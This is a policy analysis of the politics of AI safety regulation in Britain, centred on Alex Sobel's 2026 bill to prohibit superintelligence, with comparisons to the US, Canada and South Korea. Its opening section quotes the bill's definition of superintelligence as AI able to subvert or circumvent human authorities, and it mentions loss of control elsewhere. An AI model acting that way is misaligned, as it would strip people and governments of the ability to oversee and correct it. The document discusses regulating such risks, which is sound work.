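On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make the case for a new law in a short speech. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted the text.

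The bill defines superintelligence by what a system could do to the state. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers AI that could seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". This avoids a technical threshold that would soon go out of date. But nobody can confirm that a system has such an ability until the system exists, when a ban would be too late. The bill therefore also lets the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to building one. In practice, the scope of the ban would depend on how ministers used that power, so a new government could change it a great deal without repealing anything.

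Another weakness of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is its territorial reach. Its purpose clause aims to prevent development "within the United Kingdom", where Narayan says nobody has the infrastructure to do it. This makes the bill easier to support, because few British companies would lose anything, but it also means that most of the benefit would have to come from the international agreement that Sobel wants to see after the bill.

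In a letter dated 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to build "a coalition of the willing" (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and SNP politicians signed it, among others, but Stan does not say how many came from each party. Fifteen were former ministers. The signatories included Labour's former shadow chancellor John McDonnell, the Conservative peer Zac Goldsmith, the former Northern Ireland first minister Arlene Foster and the former head of the civil service Robin Butler.

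Seventy people are about 5% of the two Houses combined. Most of those named sit in the Lords, so they do not lose their seats at elections and can keep making the same argument to successive prime ministers. But peers do not write manifestos, and neither they nor backbench MPs can commit a party to a policy.

The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, though *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks. A spokesperson objected to the shutdown power because cutting off models in Britain would not stop people in other countries from building or misusing them, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). This objection probably applies to the ban as well. It is a good argument against relying on British law alone,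 but a weaker one against passing a British ban, because Britain would find it hard to ask other countries for a prohibition that it had refused to adopt.

The bill's second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's principle, was due on 13 November. Cambrian News described Lake's debate six days later as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI, so MPs probably did not debate the bill. MPs had discussed AI safety in December 2025 in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where they cannot vote on the subject, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025) explains. Bills like Sobel's rarely become law without government support.

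Support has been wider for general statements than for specific measures. More than 100 parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's call for tighter rules by December 2025, and 125 by May 2026, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. The letter supporting a bill had just over 70 names. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru sponsored an earlier amendment that would have let a minister order British data centres to shut down in an emergency. The counts are not strictly comparable, because only MPs could sponsor the amendment and the campaign had more time to collect names for its general statement. But the difference is what one would expect if more supporters agree about the danger than about a remedy.

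The statement, the letter, the bill and the amendment also all came from one organisation, ControlAI, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the group worked with Sobel on that proposal too. A single persistent campaign can still give a subject continuity that parties do not. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians and journalists, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*.

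### Public opinion

TIME reported that in a January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, 87% of British adults said they would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% wanted to outlaw the development of AI smarter than humans. City AM later reported higher figures, with 96% wanting audits of powerful systems, 95% wanting a power to shut down unsafe AI, and 90% wanting developers to obtain approval before training a frontier model. The City AM article does not give the sponsor or the wording of the questions.

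A question about shutting down "unsafe" AI already contains the judgement that the AI is unsafe, so it is unsurprising that all but 5% agreed. Without the exact questions, the figures show at most that regulation is not unpopular. They do not show that voters would punish a party for failing to deliver it.

The public's fears about AI may also differ from the risks the institute studies. In *UK Compass*, 74% believed AI would reduce the number of jobs, 59% were concerned about its effect on mental well-being and 57% worried about personal freedom. A party could respond to all of these concerns with employment law and online safety rules while closing the institute. Advocates who cite general anxiety about AI as evidence of support for testing frontier models therefore overstate what the polls show.

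The same report found that voters leaving Labour tended to go to the Greens if they still trusted the state to act, and to Reform if they did not. If that is right, worry about AI will not push the parties towards the same policy. Voters who distrust the state may want protection from AI and still dislike the idea of a government institute.

### The Climate Change Act 2008

Climate policy is the best-known British attempt to make agreement between parties last. The Commons passed the *Climate Change Act 2008* at third reading by 463 votes to 3. The Act set a target for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, required ministers to set five-year limits on emissions well in advance, and created an independent body, now called the Climate Change Committee, to advise them. Ministers must reply to the committee's annual reports on progress.

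A Labour government passed the Act, and it survived the change to a Conservative-led coalition in 2010, a Conservative government in 2015 and a Labour one in 2024, as well as every change of prime minister in between. The Conservatives had been in opposition when the Act passed, but in 2019 Theresa May's government strengthened its target from an 80% cut to net zero, by an order that the Commons approved without a vote.

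Less formal parts of the policy were easier to change. May abolished the Department of Energy and Climate Change within days of taking office in 2016, much as Burnham abolished DSIT. In 2023 Rishi Sunak postponed a 2030 ban on new petrol and diesel cars to 2035. Governments also fell short in carrying out the policy. The High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that ministers' plans for meeting the emissions limits did not comply with the Act. Because the target was still law, campaigners could use it to make ministers rewrite their plans, but it could not ensure that governments did the work well.

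The agreement ended in October 2025, when Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal the Act, arguing that the Act had raised the cost of energy. May called the pledge a "catastrophic mistake". Near-unanimous support for the Act had lasted almost 17 years, longer than three full parliaments. The Act is still in force because the Conservatives are in opposition.

The Act has outlasted the agreement that produced it, so putting a policy into law while the parties agree can delay its reversal after they stop agreeing. AI safety policy has no such law, so if the parties stopped agreeing on it, a new government could change it the day it took office.

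The agreement was also strongest while the costs were still in the future. In 2008 MPs voted for a target 42 years away, and opposition hardened once parties could blame the policy for household bills. Duties on AI developers would also look cheap at first, because they would fall on a handful of mostly American companies. A company that delayed a product in Britain or threatened to invest elsewhere would test the agreement. But a law on frontier AI would not require anyone to replace a boiler or a car, so most voters might never bear the costs, and the agreement could last longer.

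Climate policy began with a recorded vote in which MPs from almost every party took the same side, whereas the Commons has never voted on whether AI developers should have legal duties. One case cannot show how long agreement between parties usually lasts, but AI safety policy in 2026 has less recorded support among MPs than climate policy had in 2008.

### Whether a government should bind its successors

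Advocates of lasting protection usually want the present government to make its policy costly to undo. Their argument has three premises:

1. The risks from advanced AI will last longer than one parliament.
2. Expertise takes longer to rebuild than to lose.
3. Companies plan better, and invest more in safety, when they expect the rules to last.

The premise that the risks are lasting is hard to dispute, and it gives the argument its moral force. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), Sobel presents regulation as a duty to future voters as well as present ones. People too young to vote in 2029 will live with decisions taken before then. But the premise supports continued attention more than fixed rules, because AI changes so quickly that a policy suited to one parliament may be wrong for the next.

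The evidence that lost expertise is hard to rebuild is mixed. Ministers recruited the institute's first research team within months in 2023, so a new government could presumably recruit another, but it would face a tighter job market and lack the old team's contacts and experience. The premise is reasonable for the institute but largely irrelevant to legal duties, which Parliament can repeal and pass again without losing skilled staff.

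Stable rules help companies that must decide years ahead what to build. But stability alone does not favour strict rules, because a voluntary system that never changed would be just as predictable. Developers also follow American and European law, so British rules may have little effect on how they train their models. Stable British rules matter more to smaller British companies that test or insure AI systems, because their business depends on whether Britain requires such services.

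Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires that the present policy be good enough to protect, a premise advocates often leave out. To use invented numbers, suppose ministers are 70% sure that a policy is right, and that being stuck with a bad policy would do twice as much harm as losing a good one. If protection makes good and bad policies equally hard to repeal, its expected benefit is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and its expected harm is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so it is barely worthwhile. At 60% confidence the figures are 0.6 and 0.8, and ministers should leave the policy easy to change. Confidence and potential harm can vary between parts of a policy, so some parts may be worth protecting when others are not.

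The main democratic objection to binding future governments is that voters have a right to change policy. Elections would mean little if a defeated government could still control what its successor did. The objection is especially strong for AI because no party has yet put a detailed law on frontier models before voters. A government that entrenched such a law in its last months would be protecting a policy the public had never chosen.

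British constitutional law limits the danger, because no Parliament can bind the next. The *Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011*, for example, required the support of two-thirds of all MPs for most early elections. When Boris Johnson could not get that majority in 2019, Parliament passed a short Act by a simple majority and held the election anyway, and in 2022 it repealed the 2011 Act. An Act can therefore only slow a successor down. The delay is most useful against a new government that merely finds the institute inconvenient, which may decide that closing it is not worth the trouble. A government that has campaigned for a change will accept the delay.

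The most serious practical objection is that agreement between the parties can fix a mistake in place. A law written in 2023 might have based duties on the amount of computing used in training and missed risks that depend on how many AI agents a company runs at once. Near-unanimous agreement makes such mistakes more likely because it leaves few opponents to look for faults.

These objections apply much more to detailed duties on developers than to the institute. Keeping the institute by mistake would cost Britain tens of millions of pounds a year, but closing it by mistake could leave ministers facing a dangerous model with nobody in government able to assess it. There is therefore a good case for binding future governments to keep the institute, while the duties on developers should stay in a form that ministers can update with Parliament's approval.

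### What an advocate can do before 2029

Advocates can start by asking every party the same three questions about the risk, the institute and legal duties, and publishing the replies. Reform, the Greens and the SNP should come first, because the least is known about their positions. A short written promise to keep the institute and its budget is worth more than a speech about extinction, and even a party that opposes regulation can make that promise.

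Front-bench support matters more than the number of signatures. Another fifty backbenchers would add little to the campaign for Sobel's bill, but one shadow technology secretary could put a commitment in a manifesto. It should include a deadline, such as "in the first session", because Labour's 2024 promise showed how easily a government can postpone a commitment that lacks one. Shadow ministers can then discuss the plan with officials in access talks.

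It also helps to offer different parties different reasons to support the institute. Conservatives may respond to national security and to the fact that their government founded it, while Liberal Democrats have emphasised accountability. Reform's likely supporters may care more about foreign companies holding power over Britain. The parties do not have to agree on why the institute should exist, but telling each party that the institute will do something different makes a later dispute likely.

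Advocates could also press for a recorded vote while opinion is favourable. An amendment giving the institute a legal basis would be enough, and even a defeat would show which parties meant what they said. A narrow win might be more useful than a vague motion that nobody opposes. However, a vote can push a party that had no position into opposing the idea. That risk is greatest if only one party proposes the amendment, so it would help to find sponsors from at least two front benches first.

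It can be hard to notice when agreement is about to fade, because politicians seldom announce that they have stopped caring. In March 2025 Lord Holmes complained that Labour had promised AI regulation in its manifesto and again in the King's Speech, "and since then all has gone quiet" (The Independent, *Government urged to bring forward AI regulations which put 'humans at heart'*). A spokesperson replied that the government "remains committed" to legislation and would consult "in due course". When that phrase replaces a date, the commitment has probably weakened. Sobel himself blamed "competing priorities" for the delay, so the promise could lapse without any minister changing their mind.

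Other signs come from outside the government. Politicians may start to attack each other over AI, and the press may start to report it as a contest. *AI as the next political divide* (Freedman, 2026), a guest post by the polling company Focaldata, appeared in October, and PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026) followed in December. This kind of disagreement is not always harmful, since parties that compete over AI at least have to state a policy. It is more worrying when a party attacks the institute itself, or links it to something the party's voters already dislike, such as high taxes or foreign influence.

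Agreement is also fragile when it depends on one person's recent change of mind. Burnham told MPs in November that he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet and was now "extremely relieved" that he had, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. His successor may need persuading too, so advocates should find out now what the other leading figures in his party think.

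## The United States, Canada and South Korea

Donald Trump's administration came to office in 2025 opposed to its predecessor's AI safety policy, as no British government yet has. The Republican platform of 2024 had promised to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump did so on his first day back in office. Canada and South Korea also changed leaders in 2025, Canada within the same party and South Korea from one party to another. All three countries already had a government institute for AI safety. Beyond the institutes, the United States had set its policy by executive order, Canada had a bill still before parliament, and South Korea had enacted a law.

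### The order Trump revoked

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it with a signature. Biden signed his order on AI in October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The order gave agencies dozens of tasks, such as writing guidance on how to test models. It also placed a duty on developers that Britain has never imposed. Under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government and share the results of its safety tests.

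Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. Three days later he signed a new order requiring officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend or withdraw whatever conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI.

The duty on developers ended with the order. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent regulation in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but it had not finished it when Biden left office. To repeal a finished regulation, Trump's officials would normally have had to publish a proposal, invite comments and give reasons that a court would accept. Completed tasks were also harder to undo, because people could keep using a published testing guide and a newly hired researcher could stay in the job. The revocation therefore did the most harm to the parts of the policy that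 Biden's officials had not yet made more durable.

### The American institute in 2025

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards laboratory. Revoking Biden's order did not close the institute, because the order had not created it. But its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. That month Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation to the Paris summit without the institute's technical staff, and said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The press then reported that NIST might dismiss about 500 recently hired staff, a particular threat to an institute little more than a year old.

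The institute stayed open, but in June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had been used as a cover for "censorship and regulations" for too long. Taken alone, that complaint suggested that the testing would stop.

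Lutnick had the centre keep much of the institute's work. It would continue to make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 had made the institute the government's main point of contact for developers whose models needed testing, and Lutnick gave the centre the same role in very similar words.

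His list did not include loss of human control or AI's wider effects on society. It added the study of rival countries' AI systems and a duty to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The British institute's American partner may therefore have to argue against compulsory testing if Britain introduces it. Rachovitsa's claim that both institutes now deal only with security fits this list better than the British one, because Peter Kyle continued to speak of loss of control.

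The centre kept working under Trump, although it came from a predecessor's AI policy that he had campaigned against. His AI Action Plan gave it new tasks in July 2025. Over the following year it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and published guidance on the statistics of testing, according to NIST's list of its output. This fits Greasley and Hanretty's suggestion that public bodies survive by adapting to new ministers.

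### The losses of 2026

The centre's worst setbacks came more than a year after the presidency changed parties. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and some officials linked his removal to the administration's feud with the company, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

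In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to pause publication of its model assessments while agencies carried out an executive order that Trump had signed on 2 June. The order asks companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. A national security memorandum from the same week named security officials in its section on AI threats but did not include the centre. Biden's memorandum had given the centre's predecessor a leading role.

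The centre has published some work since June, so AP's statement in November that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad for the whole period. NIST's list includes assessments of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and of its successor, released in August. It also includes advice on handling incidents during training and testing, issued under a name the centre adopted only that autumn. NIST does not date the entries, so some may have appeared after AP's article. All the models named in the 2026 entries are Chinese, so the public does not have the centre's findings on the American models it has tested.

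Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models, as it had under Biden. Paul Christiano, one of the best-known researchers in the field, had joined during Biden's presidency and was still its head of AI safety.

The centre has less influence than its technical work might suggest. Earlier in 2026 the administration made Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The centre appears to have tested one of them days beforehand, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer concluded that the tests had little effect on the decision. Officials and advisers close to the president made it among themselves.

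In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. This probably explains why the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The duties listed on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The second renaming is therefore little evidence of a change in policy, whereas the first came with a change of remit.

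Funding has been the steadiest part. The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, before and after the change of party, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Inflation of 3% a year would still have cut its buying power by nearly 6%. Transformer puts the 2026 total at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. That largely explains why Transformer says the British institute has almost six times the centre's money, while AP says eight times.

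| Test | By July 2025 | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Lower; dominance in AI came first | Higher, but security officials lead |
| People | Director left; Christiano stayed | Two more directors gone; an acting head |
| Remit | Narrowed to security and competition | Same duties, new vocabulary |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements continued | Still voluntary; security officials have a larger role |
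| Money | $10 million a year | $10 million, plus a share of a loan |
| Legal basis | Reporting duty revoked; no statute | No statute; a bill has passed committee |
| Published work | Continued | Restricted from June, with some later output |

The change of party explains most of the first column but explains the second poorly, because the same president kept the centre, gave it work and then let his officials silence it. The second column is more likely due to the arrival of models such as Mythos, whose ability to carry out cyberattacks persuaded security officials to take charge.

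On 9 October 2026 Trump's new task force on AI said that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In Britain, Andy Burnham's government was promising incident reporting at almost the same time. The two governments had very different views of regulation, but both began to take AI risk more seriously in the same few months. This supports the view that events did more than the abolition of DSIT to make AI risk a higher priority in Britain.

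Both governments also brought their testing bodies closer to the head of government. Burnham did this in a published plan. In Washington, two former officials told AP that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some observers thought this might bring the centre more prominence and money, while critics feared that officials would alter or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry. Because the arrangement is informal, it is harder to check whether this happens. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has also declined to release key documents on its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement it made in September after a lawsuit.

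### Why reversal is faster in Washington

In law, a British minister can change AI safety policy about as easily as a president can. Kyle removed bias from the institute's remit without a vote, but seven months after the election, whereas Trump acted within hours of taking office. This is partly because a president-elect has about eleven weeks between the election and the inauguration to choose staff and draft orders, while a new British prime minister usually takes office the day after the election.

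American presidents can also replace far more people, including many well below the cabinet. They fill roughly 4,000 political posts, while British ministers appoint a little over a hundred special advisers. In Britain the institute's directors are officials, and nobody expected them to leave when the government changed. The White House could remove Burns in his first week, even though the government had not changed.

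Congress is the main check on a new administration's changes. It controls funding, so revoking Biden's order did not take away the centre's budget. It can also establish a body in statute, and in Lewis's study bodies with a statutory basis had about half the risk of closure. A bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, would give the centre that basis. The House science committee approved the bill in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and FedScoop reported that the vote was unanimous.

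The bill would give the centre $20 million a year, twice its present budget. Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million, and Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported that figure. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also agreed in July that the centre could use more money, partly because private companies pay much higher salaries to the people it needs. This is broader support than any bill on the British institute has had. But a committee vote is an early step, and the bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the present Congress ends in January 2027.

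A statute would also leave some of the centre's problems unsolved. Transformer describes the bill as mostly letting the centre continue its current work with more security. The bill would not require the president's advisers to act on the centre's findings.

Another reason the centre survived in 2025 and 2026 was that the companies it tests wanted it to continue. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it since Biden's presidency. In June 2026 OpenAI called for it to have more resources and responsibilities, while the administration was restricting its public work. A developer may well prefer a small technical body it knows to a review run by security agencies. But this support is awkward for a testing body, because a company can withdraw it after an unwelcome result.

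### The request to withhold models from Britain

American policy directly affected the British institute in September 2026, when Anthropic did not give it access to Mythos 5.1, a new version of one of the models that had alarmed the US government. The institute told a Commons committee in a letter that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", according to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, added that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and still had early access to some of the most capable models.

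On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Reuters repeated the report the same day in a story carried by CNA, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Cairncross, who runs that office, was among the officials who had told the American centre to stop publishing.

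Politico's sources were anonymous, but a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In a public statement, the British government neither confirmed nor denied the request but said the institute "continues to work closely" with Washington and the companies. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, wrote that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

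"Delayed" is probably a more accurate description of what the administration did to access than Infosecurity Magazine's "blocked", because the request applied only until American tests were complete. The senior American official who spoke to Politico said this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". If so, it may have covered GPT-6 Astra, which the British institute still tested before release. The companies had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion, because the administration had forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users earlier in the year.

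A delay can defeat the purpose of pre-release testing even if nobody refuses the British institute access. Suppose a developer finishes a model six weeks before its public release, and American testing comes first and takes 30 days. The British institute would have 12 days left. If the developer allowed only a month, the institute would have no time left.

According to The Straits Times, The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request. The next day Kanishka Narayan said Britain had worked with Washington and the companies to "retain" access, and that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. "Retain" suggests that access had never stopped, but Infosecurity Magazine wrote that testing had resumed. The institute's own letter indicates that it had lost access to at least one important model but kept access to others.

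Gemini also did not fully prove a recovery, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute provided later evidence for OpenAI when it published results on GPT-6.2 Astra in December. No equivalent public result shows that Anthropic has again given the institute a model before release, although the Telegraph's report implies that it may have.

Narayan credited weeks of diplomacy, including a meeting of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland and talks at the United Nations. That is plausible, but the US government may have changed its position for its own reasons, and its officials did not explain the decision to Reuters.

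Trump had been president for 20 months at the time of the dispute, so it did not follow a recent change of government in Washington. In Biden's last months, by contrast, the two countries' institutes had tested new models together before release. Some of that cooperation has survived, since NIST lists another joint exercise in 2026, under the American centre's second name. But the British institute can lose access even when its own government, budget and staff have not changed. A gap in its testing may therefore be due to something Washington did that month rather than to British ministers.

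### Canada's unpassed bill

Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue for the worst offences. Critics objected that it left "high-impact" to be defined in later regulations and that the official enforcing it would work under the minister responsible for promoting the industry. The government proposed amendments in 2023 to cover general-purpose models, but a Commons committee was still working on the bill at the end of 2024.

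On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced that he would resign, and Parliament was prorogued, which ended the session and any unfinished government bills. Mark Carney, also a Liberal, became prime minister on 14 March. Canada's House of Commons can vote to restore a bill after prorogation, but Carney called an election before Parliament returned, and after an election a government has to reintroduce its bills.

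The bill therefore fell because of how Carney's predecessor arranged the handover, not because Carney killed it, and it had already been stuck for years. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill survived the change of leader in 2026 because Parliament kept sitting. That protection depends on the outgoing leader, who may instead end the session to give the party time for a leadership contest, as happened in Canada.

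Carney did have a choice about whether to revive the policy. In May 2025 he appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister for AI, which gave the subject a higher rank in government. The next month, Solomon said the government would put less weight on warnings and regulation and would not bring back the old act as it stood. Burnham's first months also brought a promoted minister but no AI law.

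Carney's government kept the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), which Trudeau's government had opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. That is about C$10 million (roughly US$7 million) a year, less than the United States was spending on a similar body. The American centre also used the initials CAISI until 2026, so news of the two is easy to confuse. The new government had little reason to close the institute, which had a small staff and funding already promised for five years. Restoring the act, by contrast, would have taken parliamentary time and reopened the arguments of the previous three years.

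### South Korea's enacted law

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act during a constitutional crisis. President Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative, declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and the National Assembly impeached him on 14 December. Twelve days later, the Assembly passed the act, with 260 of the 264 members taking part voting in favour. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025. Lee Jae-myung of the liberal Democratic Party won the election that followed and took office on 4 June.

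The act both promotes and regulates the AI industry. Companies must tell people when they are using generative AI, and must manage the risks of "high-impact" systems in fields such as healthcare and energy. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing must also identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life. The government later set that threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same number as in Biden's order. It became part of South Korean law a year after Trump removed the threshold in the United States.

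Lee's government brought the act into force on schedule, on 22 January 2026. Some companies had asked for a delay, and in April 2025 a member of Lee's own party had proposed postponing the main duties for three years. The government rejected a long postponement but said it would impose no fines for at least the first year. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is trivial for a large developer.

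The act also covers South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024, a week before the martial law declaration. Under the act, the science minister "may" operate such an institute. This gives the institute a legal basis, but a minister who stopped funding it would probably not be violating the act.

Lee inherited the act in unusually favourable conditions. His party had held a majority in the Assembly when the act passed, and had helped to write it and voted for it. A president who had campaigned against the act would have been a much harder test of policy continuity.

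### An order, a bill and a law compared

| | United States | Canada | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main instrument | Executive order | Bill in committee | Enacted law |
| Did the governing party change? | Yes | No | Yes, for the presidency |
| What it took to end it | One signature | The end of a session | A new vote in the Assembly |
| What the new leader did | Revoked it on the first day | Declined to revive it | Brought it into force, without fines at first |
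| The safety institute | Kept, with a new name and remit | Kept | Kept |

As one would expect, the US executive order was the quickest of the three measures to make and to undo. Canada's bill had taken officials and MPs two and a half years of work but protected nothing, because an unpassed bill has no legal force. Only the South Korean law made delay an easier choice than repeal for its opponents. Even to postpone the duties, legislators had to persuade a majority to amend the act, and until they did, the date in the act still applied.

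Britain's position is weaker than Canada's was because British ministers have not introduced a frontier AI bill. It is also weaker in one respect than America's was under Biden, who imposed a reporting duty on developers, though it lasted only fifteen months.

The American, Canadian and South Korean institutes all survived the changes of 2025, as the British one survived those of 2024 and 2026. Of the four, only South Korea's was provided for in an Act. A small research body costs little, and a new government can direct it to work on different risks. Duties on developers have organised opponents and are harder to change quietly. Legal form may therefore matter more for these duties than for the survival of the institutes.

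These cases cannot prove that legal form affects whether a policy survives a change of government. If it made no difference and every policy had an even chance of surviving, the order and the bill would still be lost and the law would still survive one time in eight. The survival of the institutes is also weaker evidence than it looks. If each change of government carried a one-in-five risk of closure, all five changes would still pass without a closure about a third of the time. Both calculations treat the cases as independent, but these governments watch one another and react to the same AI models.

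The bigger difficulty is that the three policies differed not only in legal form but also in how the new government viewed them. Trump opposed the executive order, Canada's new leader had priorities other than the bill, and Lee's party had voted for South Korea's law. Lee might have kept an executive order too. Trump would have needed longer to remove a statute, but he might have tried, since his party controlled both houses of Congress from January 2025. A fairer test would need a government that opposed a law on frontier AI and had the votes to repeal it, and none of the three countries has had one yet.
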